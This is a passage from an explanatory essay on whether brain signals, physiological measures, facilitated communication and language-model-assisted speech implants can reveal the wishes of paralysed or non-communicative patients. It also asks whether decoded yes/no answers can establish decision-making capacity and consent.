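It is also unclear whether the brain represents value in the same way for different kinds of things. *Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses* (2026) compared people's brain responses when they judged how desirable various objects, events and persons were with their responses to food when they were hungry or full. Similar areas seemed to be involved, but formal tests did not find a reliable shared pattern. A decoder trained on responses to snacks may therefore be of little use for telling whether Ruth wants a single room.

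### From an active area back to a state of mind

Many careless claims about reading desires from brain scans rely on what the psychologist Russell Poldrack called reverse inference in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). An experiment shows that a brain area becomes active when people are in a certain mental state. Someone later sees activity in that area and concludes that the person being scanned is in that state. The conclusion is justified only if the area is seldom active when people are in other states.

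Poldrack tested the inference on Broca's area, one of the brain's better-known specialized regions, which textbooks link to language. In a database of published imaging results, the area was active in about 19% of comparisons involving language and 8% of the others. Activity there therefore multiplies the odds that a task involved language by about 2.3. For someone who began with even odds, the probability that the task involved language would rise to 69%, almost exactly the probability that a single yes from Ruth's decoder gave.

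In 2011 the branding consultant Martin Lindstrom wrote in the New York Times that people loved their iPhones. His evidence was activity in the insula, a fold of cortex that he associated with love and compassion. Poldrack and more than 40 colleagues replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies. It also responds to pain and disgust.

Suppose the insula is active 60% of the time when people look at something they love and 33% of the time when they look at anything else, and that they love one in ten of the things they see. Out of 1,000 things, they love 100. The insula is active for 60 of those and for 297 of the other 900. So when the insula is active, the chance that the person loves what they are looking at is 60 in 357, or about 17%, compared with 10% without the scan.

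Decoders that use patterns across many brain areas do better, and researchers can at least measure their error rates. But those rates apply only to the alternatives in the training data. A decoder trained to sort brain activity into "likes this snack" and "dislikes this snack" will also assign one of those two labels to the brain activity of a patient with a blocked catheter.

### Wanting, liking and being stirred up

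A person may not enjoy something even if a decoder correctly detects that it attracts them. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull that makes an animal pursue something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. He judges liking in rats by their faces. They lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in some rats' reward circuits. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had earlier found that electrically stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly, though their faces showed no more pleasure and sometimes more disgust. Both experiments changed how much the rats wanted food without a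 matching change in how much they liked it.

The nucleus accumbens receives much of its input from dopamine cells, so activity there may reflect this pull rather than enjoyment. Neither is the same as a settled preference. In *Exposure to Vape Products Elicits Neural Activity Patterns Indicative of Approach Motivation* (2026), researchers used EEG responses to pictures of vaping products, including activity within the first third of a second, to predict how appealing young people would later say the products were and how much they wanted them. Someone who has decided to give up vaping might well produce the same response because they still crave it, so the response would be poor evidence of what they want to do about the craving.

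Signals from the skin and heart are cruder still. The nerves that prepare the body for action also control the sweat glands in the palms, and they become more active when a person is frightened, delighted or startled. A rise in skin conductance therefore shows that a person is reacting to something, but not whether the person likes it. Heart rate is also hard to interpret because it rises with both fear and joy, and it can slow briefly when a person pays close attention, even to something unpleasant.

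*Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* (2026) found that most of the smell and prefrontal areas it examined carried information about both how pleasant an odour was and its salience, meaning how strongly it stood out as either pleasant or unpleasant. The researchers could separate the two by comparing detailed patterns of activity, but the overall amount of activity in one of these areas would not have been enough.

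*Integrating olfactory assessments in consciousness disorders* (2026) reports that minimally conscious patients tend to breathe in less when exposed to any smell, but that only about 12.9% respond differently to pleasant and unpleasant ones. Facial expressions may distinguish the two better. *New Behavioral Signs of Consciousness in Patients with Severe Brain Injuries* describes a pilot study of 11 patients. The two minimally conscious patients and three of the nine with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome grimaced, pulled away or showed a similar reaction to foul or irritating smells, but not to a rose-like one. These reactions distinguish bad smells from good ones, though a grimace at ammonia may be little more than a reflex.

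Electrodes on the face can also detect frowns and smiles too faint to see, and the frowning muscle tends to become more active when people look at unpleasant things. Unfortunately, ALS and brainstem strokes often disable these facial muscles.

### People who have never had a code

Many people with profound intellectual disabilities cannot learn a code for answering questions, such as imagining a game of tennis to mean yes, as a locked-in patient can. They usually cannot speak and understand little of what others say, and many also have severe physical disabilities. The people around them rely on their facial expressions, sounds and movements, but disagree about what these mean. Researchers have measured heart and skin responses in the hope of settling such disagreements.

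Vos and colleagues (2012), in *The tell-tale*, recorded the heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance of 27 people with severe or profound intellectual disabilities during pleasant and unpleasant stimuli. They compared these measurements with the emotions that observers saw in the participants' behaviour. Skin temperature was higher when participants showed mild negative emotions than when they showed strong ones, and the researchers suggested that measuring it could add to what carers see. But they had no independent record of what the participants felt. If an observer mistook excitement for distress, the skin measurements could not reveal the error, because the researchers had relied on the observer's judgement to interpret them.

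Automated systems have the same weakness. INSENSION, an EU-funded project, developed software that used the faces, gestures, sounds and physiology of people with profound disabilities to classify their states, such as pleasure or displeasure. Human annotators labelled the examples it learned from, drawing on what carers knew about each person. In Japan, Herbuela, Karita and colleagues built ChildSIDE, an app that also takes carers' interpretations as the correct answers. Carers enter a child's behaviour and what they think it means, and the phone adds the location and surroundings.

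A high score therefore shows that a system agrees with carers, as the caretaker's ratings did in Liu's study. Suppose a carer is right about a man's feelings 80% of the time, and a system agrees with the carer 80% of the time. If the system's disagreements are independent of the carer's mistakes, the system is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A system that copied the carer perfectly would score 100% but be right about the man only 80% of the time.

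Carers can be badly wrong about what a person likes. Green, Reid and colleagues (1988), in *Identifying reinforcers for persons with profound handicaps*, asked staff what their students liked, then offered the students various things to see which they approached. The two methods gave different results. Things the students consistently approached worked as rewards in later training, but things the staff had named worked only if the students had also approached them.

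That study needed no sensors. It gave the students a chance to act on what they wanted and tested whether they would work for it. If a person can move a hand towards a music player, or press a switch that keeps it playing, those actions are better evidence than heart monitor readings, and a system could learn from them instead of from carers' opinions. For people who can't do even that much, a carer's interpretation may be the only label available, and it would at least help to have several people record theirs separately.

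### Comfort and choice

Passive signals have advantages for judging whether a patient is comfortable. The patient does not have to understand a question, remember a code or stay awake for a training session. A sensor can run all night, when no one who knows the patient is there. Mistakes also tend to do little harm. If a man's heart rate jumps and a nurse checks his catheter and finds nothing wrong, she has lost a few minutes.

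She can also test her interpretation by changing something. If his heart rate falls each time staff turn him onto his left side and rises when they turn him back, position is probably the cause. Staff would have to repeat this on different days and in a different order, since a heart can slow down simply because they have stopped moving him. Even then, a lower heart rate might mean that he is less interested rather than more comfortable. It is still useful when combined with his facial expression, his breathing and what a carer remembers about him, and dismissing it because it falls short of an answer would leave people who can't answer worse off.

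A more ambitious argument is that passive signals could also settle choices when a scan can predict what a person would choose and her relatives would otherwise have to guess. This is reasonable for small, familiar things. A model that could predict which of two foods or songs a patient prefers would be useful if it was right more often than her family, and the family could watch her reaction and switch to the other one if she seemed to dislike the first.

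It fails for larger choices, even if the predictions become much better. A woman who is terrified of needles may want an injection because of what it will do next month. Her pupils, skin and heart would all register the fear, and a decoder might register a strong wish to avoid the needle. All of these readings would be accurate. The woman who put her daughter's visit ahead of pain relief was in the same position.

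A person reacts to what is in front of her, but her choice can also depend on things she has only heard about, and it can change when she learns something new. Predicting her choice would require knowing what she believes about the injection and how much she cares about next month. Andrea, who wanted to die only if she would never improve, could have shown the same distress on a scan whatever her prognosis.

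Accurate predictions would still be useful to a surrogate, alongside what the patient used to say and how she lived. But they would not show that she had considered the matter and decided, as consent requires. If a patient has never been able to weigh such a decision, there may be no choice for a scan to find. Her comfort and distress are then among the best evidence of what is good for her, and the people deciding for her should give them great weight.

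## Whose words are they when a helper or a language model completes the message?

A patient who can only answer yes or no depends on other people to think of the right question. They would not need this if they could produce whole sentences, but few severely paralysed people can do so unaided. Someone may have to steady their hand over a keyboard, or a computer may have to infer the words from an incomplete signal. The helper or the computer may then end up writing the message instead of the patient.

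### A hand on the keyboard

In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while that person types. Both can influence which keys are pressed, and the helper may not know who is choosing the letters.

Researchers can find out who is choosing the words by controlling what the helper sees. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, by Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, describes a 1993 experiment in which Wheeler and colleagues used a T-shaped screen to show the typist and the helper pictures separately, then asked the pair to type the name of the typist's picture. The pairs succeeded only when both people had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, the only ones they named correctly were the helper's. If the typists had been choosing the letters, the helper's picture should have made no difference. The helpers were steering the typing without noticing,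 as people do with the pointer on a Ouija board.

Saloviita and colleagues tested 11 helpers and 11 people who had autism or severe developmental delays. According to the summary in *Controlled Studies*, the sessions resembled the participants' normal therapy and took place in familiar surroundings with staff they knew, which makes it harder to blame wrong answers on nervousness. The tasks included naming objects, reading and describing a picture. Again, whether the typed answer was right depended on whether the helper knew it.

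Doctors considered Rom Houben, a Belgian, vegetative for more than 20 years after a car crash. The neurologist Steven Laureys, whose group in Liège also took part in the tennis-and-house experiment, concluded that he was conscious. In November 2009, news outlets around the world quoted fluent messages that Houben had apparently typed through facilitated communication, with a speech therapist holding his hand. ABC News' *Words of Man Thought to be 'Vegetable' Were False* repeats one about the day doctors discovered what was really wrong with him: "it was my second birth". He was said to be writing a book.

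Laureys had checked by showing Houben his car keys, and the first word Houben typed was "key". But KPBS's *Story Of Book-Writing Coma Patient Debunked* (2010) reports that the helper had been in the room and could have seen the keys too. In a stricter test with a different helper, Laureys's team showed Houben objects or told him words, 15 in all, while the helper was outside, then brought the helper back. *Dr. Laureys Admits Facilitated Communication Failure* (2010) reports that Houben did not type any of them correctly. Two of the three brain-injured patients whom Laureys tested this way failed.

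Laureys had also tried to repeat the test with the original helper, but got replies such as "I don't want to do the test" and "You don't trust me". These replies didn't show who was writing, since they could plausibly have come from a man whom doctors had misjudged for two decades or from a helper who was writing the messages without realising it.

Houben may still have been conscious. His brain scans suggested that the old diagnosis was wrong, and the failed typing test did not change that. According to the Center for Inquiry (2010), staff where he lived had searched unsuccessfully for two years for tiny eye or body movements that he could use as a code. If he was aware, he had to listen while someone else spoke in his name, and he had no way to object.

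These tests all check whether a message contains information that only the patient had. "Apple" passes if only the patient saw the apple, but "I'm glad you came" fails because anyone could have written it. The tests need a fact that someone can check, so they can't directly confirm a wish. They do show whether information from the patient is reaching the message, so clinics have reason to run them before relying on any typed wish and to repeat them whenever the helper changes.

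### Filling in the sounds

A language model has learned from large amounts of text which words usually go together, and speech interfaces use this to make up for unclear brain signals. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such interface works.

Four arrays of 64 electrodes record from the part of the motor cortex that controls speech while the user tries to talk. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates the probability that the user is attempting each of the 39 sounds of American English, or is silent. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sequences that match those sounds and are likely in English. When the user finishes a sentence, a larger language model ranks the leading candidates again, and the top-ranked one becomes the final text.

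In simplified form, the system ranks sentences like this:

score = how well the sentence fits the brain signal × how likely the sentence is in ordinary English

This is Bayes' rule again. The language model supplies the prior, as Ruth's family did when they guessed whether she wanted to move.

Suppose Ruth has such an implant and tries to say, "I can sleep with the pain." Her signal is weak and favours "can" over "can't" by only three to one. But in the text the model learned from, "I can't sleep with the pain" is 20 times as common as the sentence she intends. Combining the two gives odds of 20 to 3 for "can't", a probability of 87%. The screen shows a fluent sentence that means the opposite of what she meant, and a nurse may offer her a drug she doesn't need. If her signal had favoured "can" by 200 to one, the right sentence would have won by ten to one.

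Engineers use language models because they make decoding more accurate on average. If 21 patients had signals as weak as Ruth's, and 20 meant "can't" while one meant "can", a decoder that relied only on the signal would be right about three-quarters of the time. With a language model, it would print "can't" for everyone and be right for 20 of the 21, or 95%, but wrong for the one patient with something unusual to say. Liu's caretaker introduced the same bias against unusual messages by rating answers on how believable they were.

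A language model also makes mistakes harder to spot. When the German implant patient's speller failed, it usually produced gibberish. Card and colleagues list some of their system's errors, and many are passable English. Their user rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct and "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as wrong. A listener might question the first sentence but would have little reason to question the second.

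### Two million words at home

*Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) names the user, a man in his forties with ALS, as Casey Harrell. He could still move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck. People trained to understand his remaining speech could follow him at about seven words a minute.

With the implant he averaged 56. Over 19 months, he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, produced 183,060 sentences and kept a full-time job. In tests where he read sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got 99.2% of words right. These tests are a version of the blinded picture test because the decoder had no access to the sentence on the screen.

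His own sentences came out less accurately. He rated 53.3% of them as correct straight away and corrected another 12.9% himself. He rated 26.1% as mostly correct, meaning that about two-thirds or more of the words were right. The remaining 8% or so were wrong. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if 99.2% of words had been right and errors had been independent, roughly 92% of sentences would have been perfect.

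Part of the gap comes from how he spoke. At home he gradually switched to mouthing words silently, which he found less tiring. In the reading tests, mouthing was faster but only 96.5% accurate, and at that rate about 68% of 11-word sentences would be perfect. He also used older decoders for most of the 19 months and often ran several sentences together. Still, accuracy in conversation falls short of 99%, and a "mostly correct" sentence can mean the opposite of what he intended if the missing word is "not".

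At home, only Harrell knew what he had meant to say, so the researchers had to rely on his ratings. He had a reason to rate honestly, because the system used the sentences he confirmed to retrain its decoder. He also said he pressed the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time.

The words appear on a screen as he tries to speak. When he has finished, he can correct them, rate them, and either have a synthetic voice read them aloud or send them to his computer as typed text. He does most of this by looking at on-screen buttons for half a second to a second. He can also spell out a word the decoder keeps missing, or switch on a privacy mode in which the system saves nothing.

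He can therefore use his eyes to reject a sentence without relying on the speech decoder or the language model. Together with the reading tests, this makes the case that the words are his about as strong as it could be. A completely locked-in patient would lack that second channel. If Ruth could approve or reject sentences only through her yes-or-no decoder, which is right 70% of the time, about three in ten of the wrong sentences she tried to reject would get through.

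Newer systems may remove the chance to check the words before others hear them. *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (The Straits Times, November 2026) reported on researchers at the University of California, Davis, who turn brain signals directly into a voice with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. When they reanalysed the signals of a 46-year-old man with ALS, 94% of the words were intelligible, though outside experts wanted to see that result in real time. A delay that short leaves no time to revise the start of a sentence once its end is known, so a language model has less opportunity to add words he didn't intend. But he also hears each word at the same time as everyone else, too late to stop it.

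### Thinking a sentence and saying it

Trying to speak is exhausting for someone whose muscles barely respond. Some researchers therefore want to decode inner speech, the words people say silently in their heads. A device that does this could voice things its user never meant to say.

Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, investigated both possibilities in four people with implants: a woman with ALS, a woman who had had a brainstem stroke, a man with ALS who could move only his eyes, and Harrell. Inner speech produced much the same patterns in their motor cortex as attempted speech, but weaker.

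Three of the four silently said sentences the researchers gave them, and a decoder turned the signals into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rate was 14 to 33%, depending on the person. When the researchers tried 125,000 words with Harrell and the woman who had had a stroke, it was 26 to 54%. That is too unreliable for a conversation about treatment, but far better than chance.

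The researchers then looked for inner speech they had not asked for. They had the woman with ALS memorise three arrows and move a joystick in the same directions, and told her nothing about using words. A decoder could still identify the arrows better than chance from an area that also represents speech, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. It could not do so when she had to remember only one arrow, or when she had to copy a shape made of three lines, which is easier to picture than to describe.

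Harrell and the woman who had had a stroke counted shapes of a particular colour in a crowded grid, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. An ordinary language model could have produced that result by itself, because "four" often follows "three" in text. Kunz and colleagues therefore used a model whose output for each number did not depend on the one before. They also applied it to recordings of unrelated sentences, and the decoded numbers did not rise. This is good evidence that the counting came from the participants.

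When Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about something, such as a favourite film quote, the decoder produced more words than when they asked participants to clear their minds. The text was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. They chose not to publish it, partly for privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it reflected what the participants had been thinking. That caution seems right, since a language model can also produce an occasional plausible phrase from noise.

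Hearing speech also activates these areas. In one test with seven words, a decoder was right 92% of the time when the woman with the stroke was listening to a word, and 80% of the time when she was trying to say one aloud. A badly designed system might therefore transcribe the nurse's question as part of the patient's reply.

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. One, for systems that decode attempted speech, was to train the decoder on examples of inner speech labelled as silence. The decoder learned to ignore inner speech without getting worse at decoding attempted speech. It was helped by a difference in brain activity between the two that seems to reflect the intention to move. This difference was present even in the man who could move only his eyes. They have tried this safeguard only on recordings so far.

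For systems that decode inner speech, the researchers added an unlocking phrase. The decoder produced nothing unless the user first silently said "chitty chitty bang bang", which few people think by accident. Stanford Medicine (2025) gives "as above, so below" as another example. The woman with ALS tried the system in real time on 40 sentences, once with the phrase and once without. The system correctly unlocked or stayed locked in 79 of the 80 trials.

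Only 40 of those trials could have revealed an accidental unlocking. Even if none did, the true rate could be several per cent, which is a lot for someone who thinks in words all day. The researchers had also set the language model's probability for the phrase at 50 per cent, which matched the test, but the phrase would be rare in daily life. A lower setting would prevent some accidental unlockings, but the user would sometimes have to repeat the phrase.

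Even a perfect decoder of inner speech would need something like this unlocking phrase. Suppose a visitor has stayed too long and Ruth thinks, "Please go home." She would never say it, because the visitor is lonely and has come a long way. If a device spoke the sentence, every word would match her thought, but she would not have asked anyone to leave. In Grice's terms, she did not intend to affect an audience. People also rehearse sentences, remember what others said and argue with themselves, so a transcript of their inner speech would include many wishes they don't hold. The unlocking phrase lets Ruth choose when the device speaks her thoughts, although it could still speak a stray one before she locks it again.

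### When a decoded sentence belongs to the speaker

*Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) argues that accuracy, control and ownership are separate, and that a speech device can achieve one without the others.

A device is accurate in the sense that matters to its user if it produces what the user meant to say. Maslen and Rainey point out that this is often hard to judge. Someone reaching for a cup has a clear goal, but people often start a sentence with only a vague idea of what they want to say and choose the words as they go. There may be no finished sentence in their head to compare with the output.

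Control includes deciding whether anything is said, shaping how it is said, and stopping it partway through. The unlocking phrase provides the first, and Harrell's correction screen provides much of the second.

A user owns a sentence if, after reflecting on it and knowing that the device had influenced it, they would endorse it as fitting their character or could give other reasons for standing by it. If the device reproduces an intrusive thought word for word, the sentence is accurate, but the user does not own it. The user may still own a sentence that the device finishes in a way they had not planned, just as people sometimes say, "You took the words out of my mouth." Responsibility is separate from ownership. A user who knows that the device sometimes produces unintended speech may be to blame for leaving it on during a funeral, even if the insult it produced wasn't really theirs.

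This is a convincing account of what it means to stand by a sentence, but it is a poor guide to what somebody wants right now. Maslen and Rainey allow that a person could own a sentence now because she wrote and endorsed similar things in the past, even if the device predicted most of it. Suppose a model trained on Ruth's old messages writes, "I'd love to hear some Schubert," while she is asleep. She might well endorse that if someone woke her and asked. But the sentence is no better evidence of what she wants this afternoon than a guess by a friend who knows her taste in music. To show what she wants now, she has to endorse the sentence at the time, using a signal that the model did not generate. Maslen and Rainey also accept that checks on important decisions may need to be stricter than the test for ownership.

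Even real endorsement can be unreliable. People partly find out what they think by hearing themselves talk, so Maslen and Rainey worry that a device could suggest a view that its user then takes for their own. The effect might be stronger if the device uses a copy of the person's old voice, as Harrell's does. Harrell's system also shows the text silently first, which gives the user a chance to disagree before anyone hears it.

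With predictive text on a phone, people see the suggested words before they press send. Maslen and Rainey saw this drafting stage as a major advantage and expected continuous speech devices to lack it. Harrell's system is more like texting than they predicted. The direct voice from Davis is closer to what they expected.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the message. *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control* distinguishes using a device as an instrument, for example to report a care need, from using it to express opinions and emotions. Accuracy may matter more for instrumental use, and speed and fluency for expression. Harrell may not care about one wrong word in ten when he is joking with a friend, but he should have to confirm every word when he is telling a nurse which drug he is allergic to.

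### Picking a reply from a list

A language model can go further and propose whole replies, so the user only has to pick one. This could greatly help someone who communicates very slowly. The German implant patient spelled about one character a minute, so a 40-character sentence would have taken him about 40 minutes. A model could also suggest things that nobody in the room would have thought to ask about, such as sore feet.

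Saving this effort also makes the choice harder to interpret. Someone who can send a roughly suitable reply now, or spend 40 minutes writing the right one, will often settle for the suggestion. Choosing it shows that it was good enough, which is weaker evidence of what the person wanted to say than a message they had spelled out themselves. If the model learns from that choice, it will offer similar replies next time.

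Choosing from a list can still express a wish. A person who answers "tea" when a nurse offers tea or coffee has said what they want, even though the nurse supplied both words. But the choice is evidence only about how the options differ. Suppose a model offers Ruth "I'd like to go outside, because fresh air always cheers me up" and "I'd rather stay in and rest". Picking the first gives some reason to think she wants to go outside, but no reason to think that fresh air cheers her up.

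When a woman chooses one of four suggested replies, her choice conveys at most as much information as two yes-or-no answers, however eloquent the reply is. A daughter who sees only the finished message may think her mother composed it. Staff should therefore keep the rejected suggestions alongside the one she chose, and mark the message as selected rather than written.

They also can't judge the message by whether it sounds like her. The model wrote every option to suit the conversation, and perhaps to match her style, so a randomly chosen one would sound like her too. A system that skipped the message and acted on her signal directly would leave her family even less to check.

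A blinded test can show whether Ruth herself is choosing. One nurse tells her privately that her sister is coming on Thursday and doesn't enter it in the system. A second nurse, who doesn't know the day, asks Ruth when her sister is coming, and the model offers four days in random order. Someone guessing would get five such questions right in a row about once in 1,000 attempts.

The test should also include some lists where every answer is wrong, and a "none of these" option. If Ruth picks a wrong day from those lists, she may also be accepting replies that don't say what she wants.

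## Does a decoded answer amount to consent?

Suppose Victor, a man in his forties, has shown no behavioural response since a car crash three years ago. In a scanner, he answers questions by imagining tennis for yes and the rooms of his house for no. He has correctly answered 19 of 20 questions with known answers. The tendons in his left arm have shortened, and his fingers have curled so tightly that the nails dig into his palm. A surgeon offers to lengthen the tendons under general anaesthetic. Victor answers no when a doctor asks whether he wants the operation, and answers no again a week later.

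If the decoder is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, two decoded noes multiply the odds that the patient meant no by 361, which leaves little doubt about his answer. But the staff still don't know whether he has refused the operation, which would oblige the surgeon not to operate, or has only told them that he dislikes the idea.

### Four abilities and one particular decision

A surgeon normally needs the patient's informed consent, and only a patient with decision-making capacity can give it. *Empowering the voiceless* (Istace, 2022) lists the abilities that doctors usually look for: understanding the relevant information, appreciating the consequences of the options, reasoning about them and communicating a choice.

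For Victor, understanding means grasping what the surgeon would do, why, and what could go wrong. Appreciation means recognising that this applies to him. He might understand that shortened tendons pull fingers shut and still believe his own hand is fine. Reasoning means comparing the operation with the alternatives based on what he cares about. To express a choice, he has to communicate a decision and stick to it long enough for someone to act on it.

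Many doctors assess these abilities with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a semi-structured interview. The doctor explains the condition and the treatment, has the patient describe both in their own words, and asks which option they prefer and why. The interview works only if the patient can talk at some length.

Capacity is specific to a decision because some decisions are much harder than others. A man who can choose between two physiotherapy schedules may be unable to weigh the risks of brain surgery. A diagnosis alone doesn't determine whether a person has capacity. Istace notes that most people with major depression reportedly have the capacity to decide about their treatment, although depression can impair appreciation. Many clinicians also use a sliding scale, requiring more ability when the stakes are higher.

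### Asking about a splint

In *Assessing Decision-Making Capacity After Severe Brain Injury*, Peterson (2016) proposes adapting the interview to patients who can only answer yes or no. The doctor gives a very short account of one treatment, which Peterson calls a vignette, and then asks questions about it. One sample vignette is about physiotherapy, and another is about joining a study of amantadine, a drug that can speed recovery from brain injury.

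Victor's doctor could start with something simpler than surgery, such as a splint. She tells him that his left hand is curling shut, that a splint worn at night could stop his fingers from stiffening further, and that it may hurt at first. Then she asks:

| Question | Expected answer | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Is the splint for your left hand? | Yes | Understanding |
| Would you wear it during the day? | No | Understanding |
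| Could it hurt at first? | Yes | Understanding |
| Would it cure your paralysis? | No | Understanding |
| Are your own fingers curling shut? | Yes | Appreciation |
| Could the splint make a difference that matters to you? | Either | Appreciation |
| Would you put up with some sore nights to stop your fingers stiffening? | Either | Reasoning |
| If it still hurt after a month, would you keep wearing it? | Either | Reasoning |
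| Do you want to try the splint? | Either | Expressing a choice |
| Do you want to go without it? | The opposite of the last answer | Expressing a choice |

Five of these questions have answers the doctor can check, and someone guessing would get all five right once in 32 attempts. But decoding errors can make a capable patient look incapable. With a decoder that is right 95% of the time, a patient who understood everything would have a 77% chance of a perfect score. With a decoder like Ruth's, which is right 70% of the time, the chance falls to 17%.

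Slow answers can do the same. *Mosaic Decisionmaking and Reemergent Agency after Severe Brain Injury* (Fins, 2018) describes Maggie Worthen, a young woman left minimally conscious by a brain injury. Researchers who scanned her at first thought she hadn't responded to their questions, but later found that her answers had come so late that they were hidden in the recording of the next question. The expected answers to the first five splint questions alternate, so a patient who was always one question behind would get almost all of them wrong. Someone guessing would rarely do that badly, so the doctor would have reason to try again with longer pauses.

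Ten questions at five minutes each would take 50 minutes in the scanner. The man in Monti's experiment gave no readable answer to his sixth question.

Even with a perfect decoder and a tireless patient, appreciation and reasoning are hard to test this way. Suppose Victor says that the splint could not make a difference that matters to him. He may not believe that anything is wrong with his hand, which would count against his capacity. Or he may have decided that straighter fingers he can't move aren't worth the sore nights, which is a good reason. His answer to the question about his own fingers would help to distinguish these, but the doctor has to think of asking it. Farisco, Laureys and Evers (2014), in *Externalization of Consciousness*, also question whether patients with disorders of consciousness perceive the same emotional meaning in what their doctors tell them. A patient could correctly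 answer that the splint may hurt without feeling any of the reluctance this would cause in other people.

Reasoning is harder still to assess with yes-or-no answers, because an interviewer learns about it mainly by asking why. Such answers can show that a patient's choices are consistent, but someone who refused anything painful without considering the benefits would also choose consistently. The interviewer can suggest reasons, but the patient can then only accept or reject them.

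Victor's real reason for refusing could be that he woke up unable to move the last time doctors sedated him, and he thinks it could happen again. If he could say so, the surgeon would explain that the crash had paralysed him, not the sedation, and he might change his mind. But the doctor asks about pain, scars and the length of his recovery, and he truthfully answers that none of these is why he said no, so she may conclude that he has no reason.

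A patient who can spell doesn't have this problem. In an article on end-of-life decisions by completely locked-in patients, Poppe and Elger (2023) argue that a doctor could assess the capacity of a patient who can spell in the same way as anyone else's, only more slowly. They want people with ALS in particular to be assessed individually, because almost half have no cognitive impairment while about 14% have dementia. The German implant patient could have spelled "Asleep last time", which has 16 characters including spaces, in about a quarter of an hour.

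### Assembling capacity from its parts

In a 2013 article, the philosopher Andrew Peterson and several colleagues first proposed using a scanner to assess capacity. They suggested dividing each of the four abilities into simpler mental functions and testing those. Istace reports that understanding, for example, would require functions such as storing information, sustaining attention and forming new memories after the injury. Researchers could look for some of these functions in passive brain responses, so the patient would not have to answer a question about each one.

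Peterson gives the example of a man he calls Mr R., who had a severe brain injury in a road accident in December 1999. Doctors believed he was permanently vegetative, and 20 bedside examinations in 2012 and 2013 found no sign of awareness. But in a scanner, he correctly identified his own name, the date and the name of his support worker. He had met the support worker after the accident, so he must have formed at least one new memory. He also answered that he was not in pain.

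The best argument for the proposal is fairness. The standard interview requires speech or something close to it, so when a patient fails it because he can't talk, that doesn't show he thinks poorly. If doctors don't look for another method, they treat a communication problem as a mental one. *Assessing residual reasoning ability in overtly non-communicative patients using fMRI* also suggests developing scanner tests for a broad range of cognitive abilities, since decisions about care require patients to understand complex questions and make logical inferences.

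Deciding about an operation requires attention, memory and vocabulary, but these abilities aren't enough. If reliable tests showed that Victor couldn't remember the surgeon's explanation for more than a few seconds, that would be strong evidence that he couldn't weigh it. Passing the tests would be much weaker evidence that he could. Some people with brain injuries can remember a list of words and follow a conversation, yet deny that a paralysed arm is their own. Such a person might pass every test of memory and attention and still be unable to decide about surgery on that arm.

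The ethicist Ralf Jox makes the objection in the title of his 2013 reply, *Interface cannot replace interlocution*. Glannon similarly suspects that some behavioural interaction may be needed to confirm capacity, even if future devices can detect complex thoughts. This requirement seems too strict. The German implant patient made no visible movements, but he asked for things nobody had suggested and proposed improvements to the software. If he could also have explained a medical decision and answered objections to it, it is hard to see what a movement would have added. The objection is much stronger for a patient like Victor, who can only answer yes or no.

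Peterson and his colleagues had considered the objection that a patient's values might change after an injury, which could be taken as a sign of lost capacity. In *Stable value sets, psychological well-being, and the disability paradox* (2013), the philosopher L. Syd M Johnson replies that such changes do not show lost capacity. Severely disabled people often report being happier than others expect, and one explanation is "response shift", a change in values and expectations after a life-altering injury. Suppose Victor once had two knee operations so that he could keep playing football, and his sister says that before his injury he would have agreed to the hand operation at once. He may now care more about avoiding hospital than about having a straight hand. If doctors doubted his capacity only because this change surprised them, he would have the right to decide only when he agreed with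 his past self.

According to Istace, Peterson's 2013 article excludes high-stakes decisions, including invasive procedures, until the method has better foundations. Peterson later limited his approach to some low- and medium-stakes decisions because it produces weaker evidence than the standard interview. Victor could therefore accept or refuse the splint, but even his most optimistic supporters would not yet let his answers decide whether he has surgery.

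### How much is a doubtful answer worth?

Emanuel Cabral and Judy Illes, neuroethicists at the University of British Columbia, are more sceptical. Poppe and Elger report that Cabral and Illes think communication through fMRI fails to establish capacity in patients with traumatic brain injuries in general. In an interview with the Centre for Brain Health, Illes said there was a "huge leap" from a spelling board to a statistical interpretation of brain signals. She said researchers would have to be "absolutely certain" that the decoded answers were what patients meant and that they reflected intact decision-making abilities.

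She and Cabral were discussing physician-assisted death, where such caution is understandable, but absolute certainty would be impossible to meet as a general standard. A doctor who interviews a talkative patient with mild dementia isn't certain either. If the staff ignore Victor's answer about the splint, someone else has to decide for him, and that person may get it wrong too.

Their doubts are justified in the case of the operation. Victor's 19 correct answers are good evidence that he can hear, remember facts and use the code, but very little evidence about whether he can weigh the risk of an anaesthetic against the benefit to his hand. On this view he has not validly refused, and his sister decides as his surrogate. This doesn't settle how much his "no" should influence her.

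Glannon has come closer to accepting such answers. In 2014 he warned doctors not to read too much into them and pointed out that no algorithm can determine how much cognitive and emotional ability is enough for capacity. But Poppe and Elger quote a later article in which he defends "a weaker version of informed consent and decisional capacity" for some minimally conscious patients. These patients would need more awareness and cognitive function than most others in that state, and would have to express their preferences clearly through yes-or-no answers. Glannon had life-sustaining care in mind, but if weaker consent can be enough there, it should presumably be enough for Victor to refuse hand surgery, provided he meets the same conditions.

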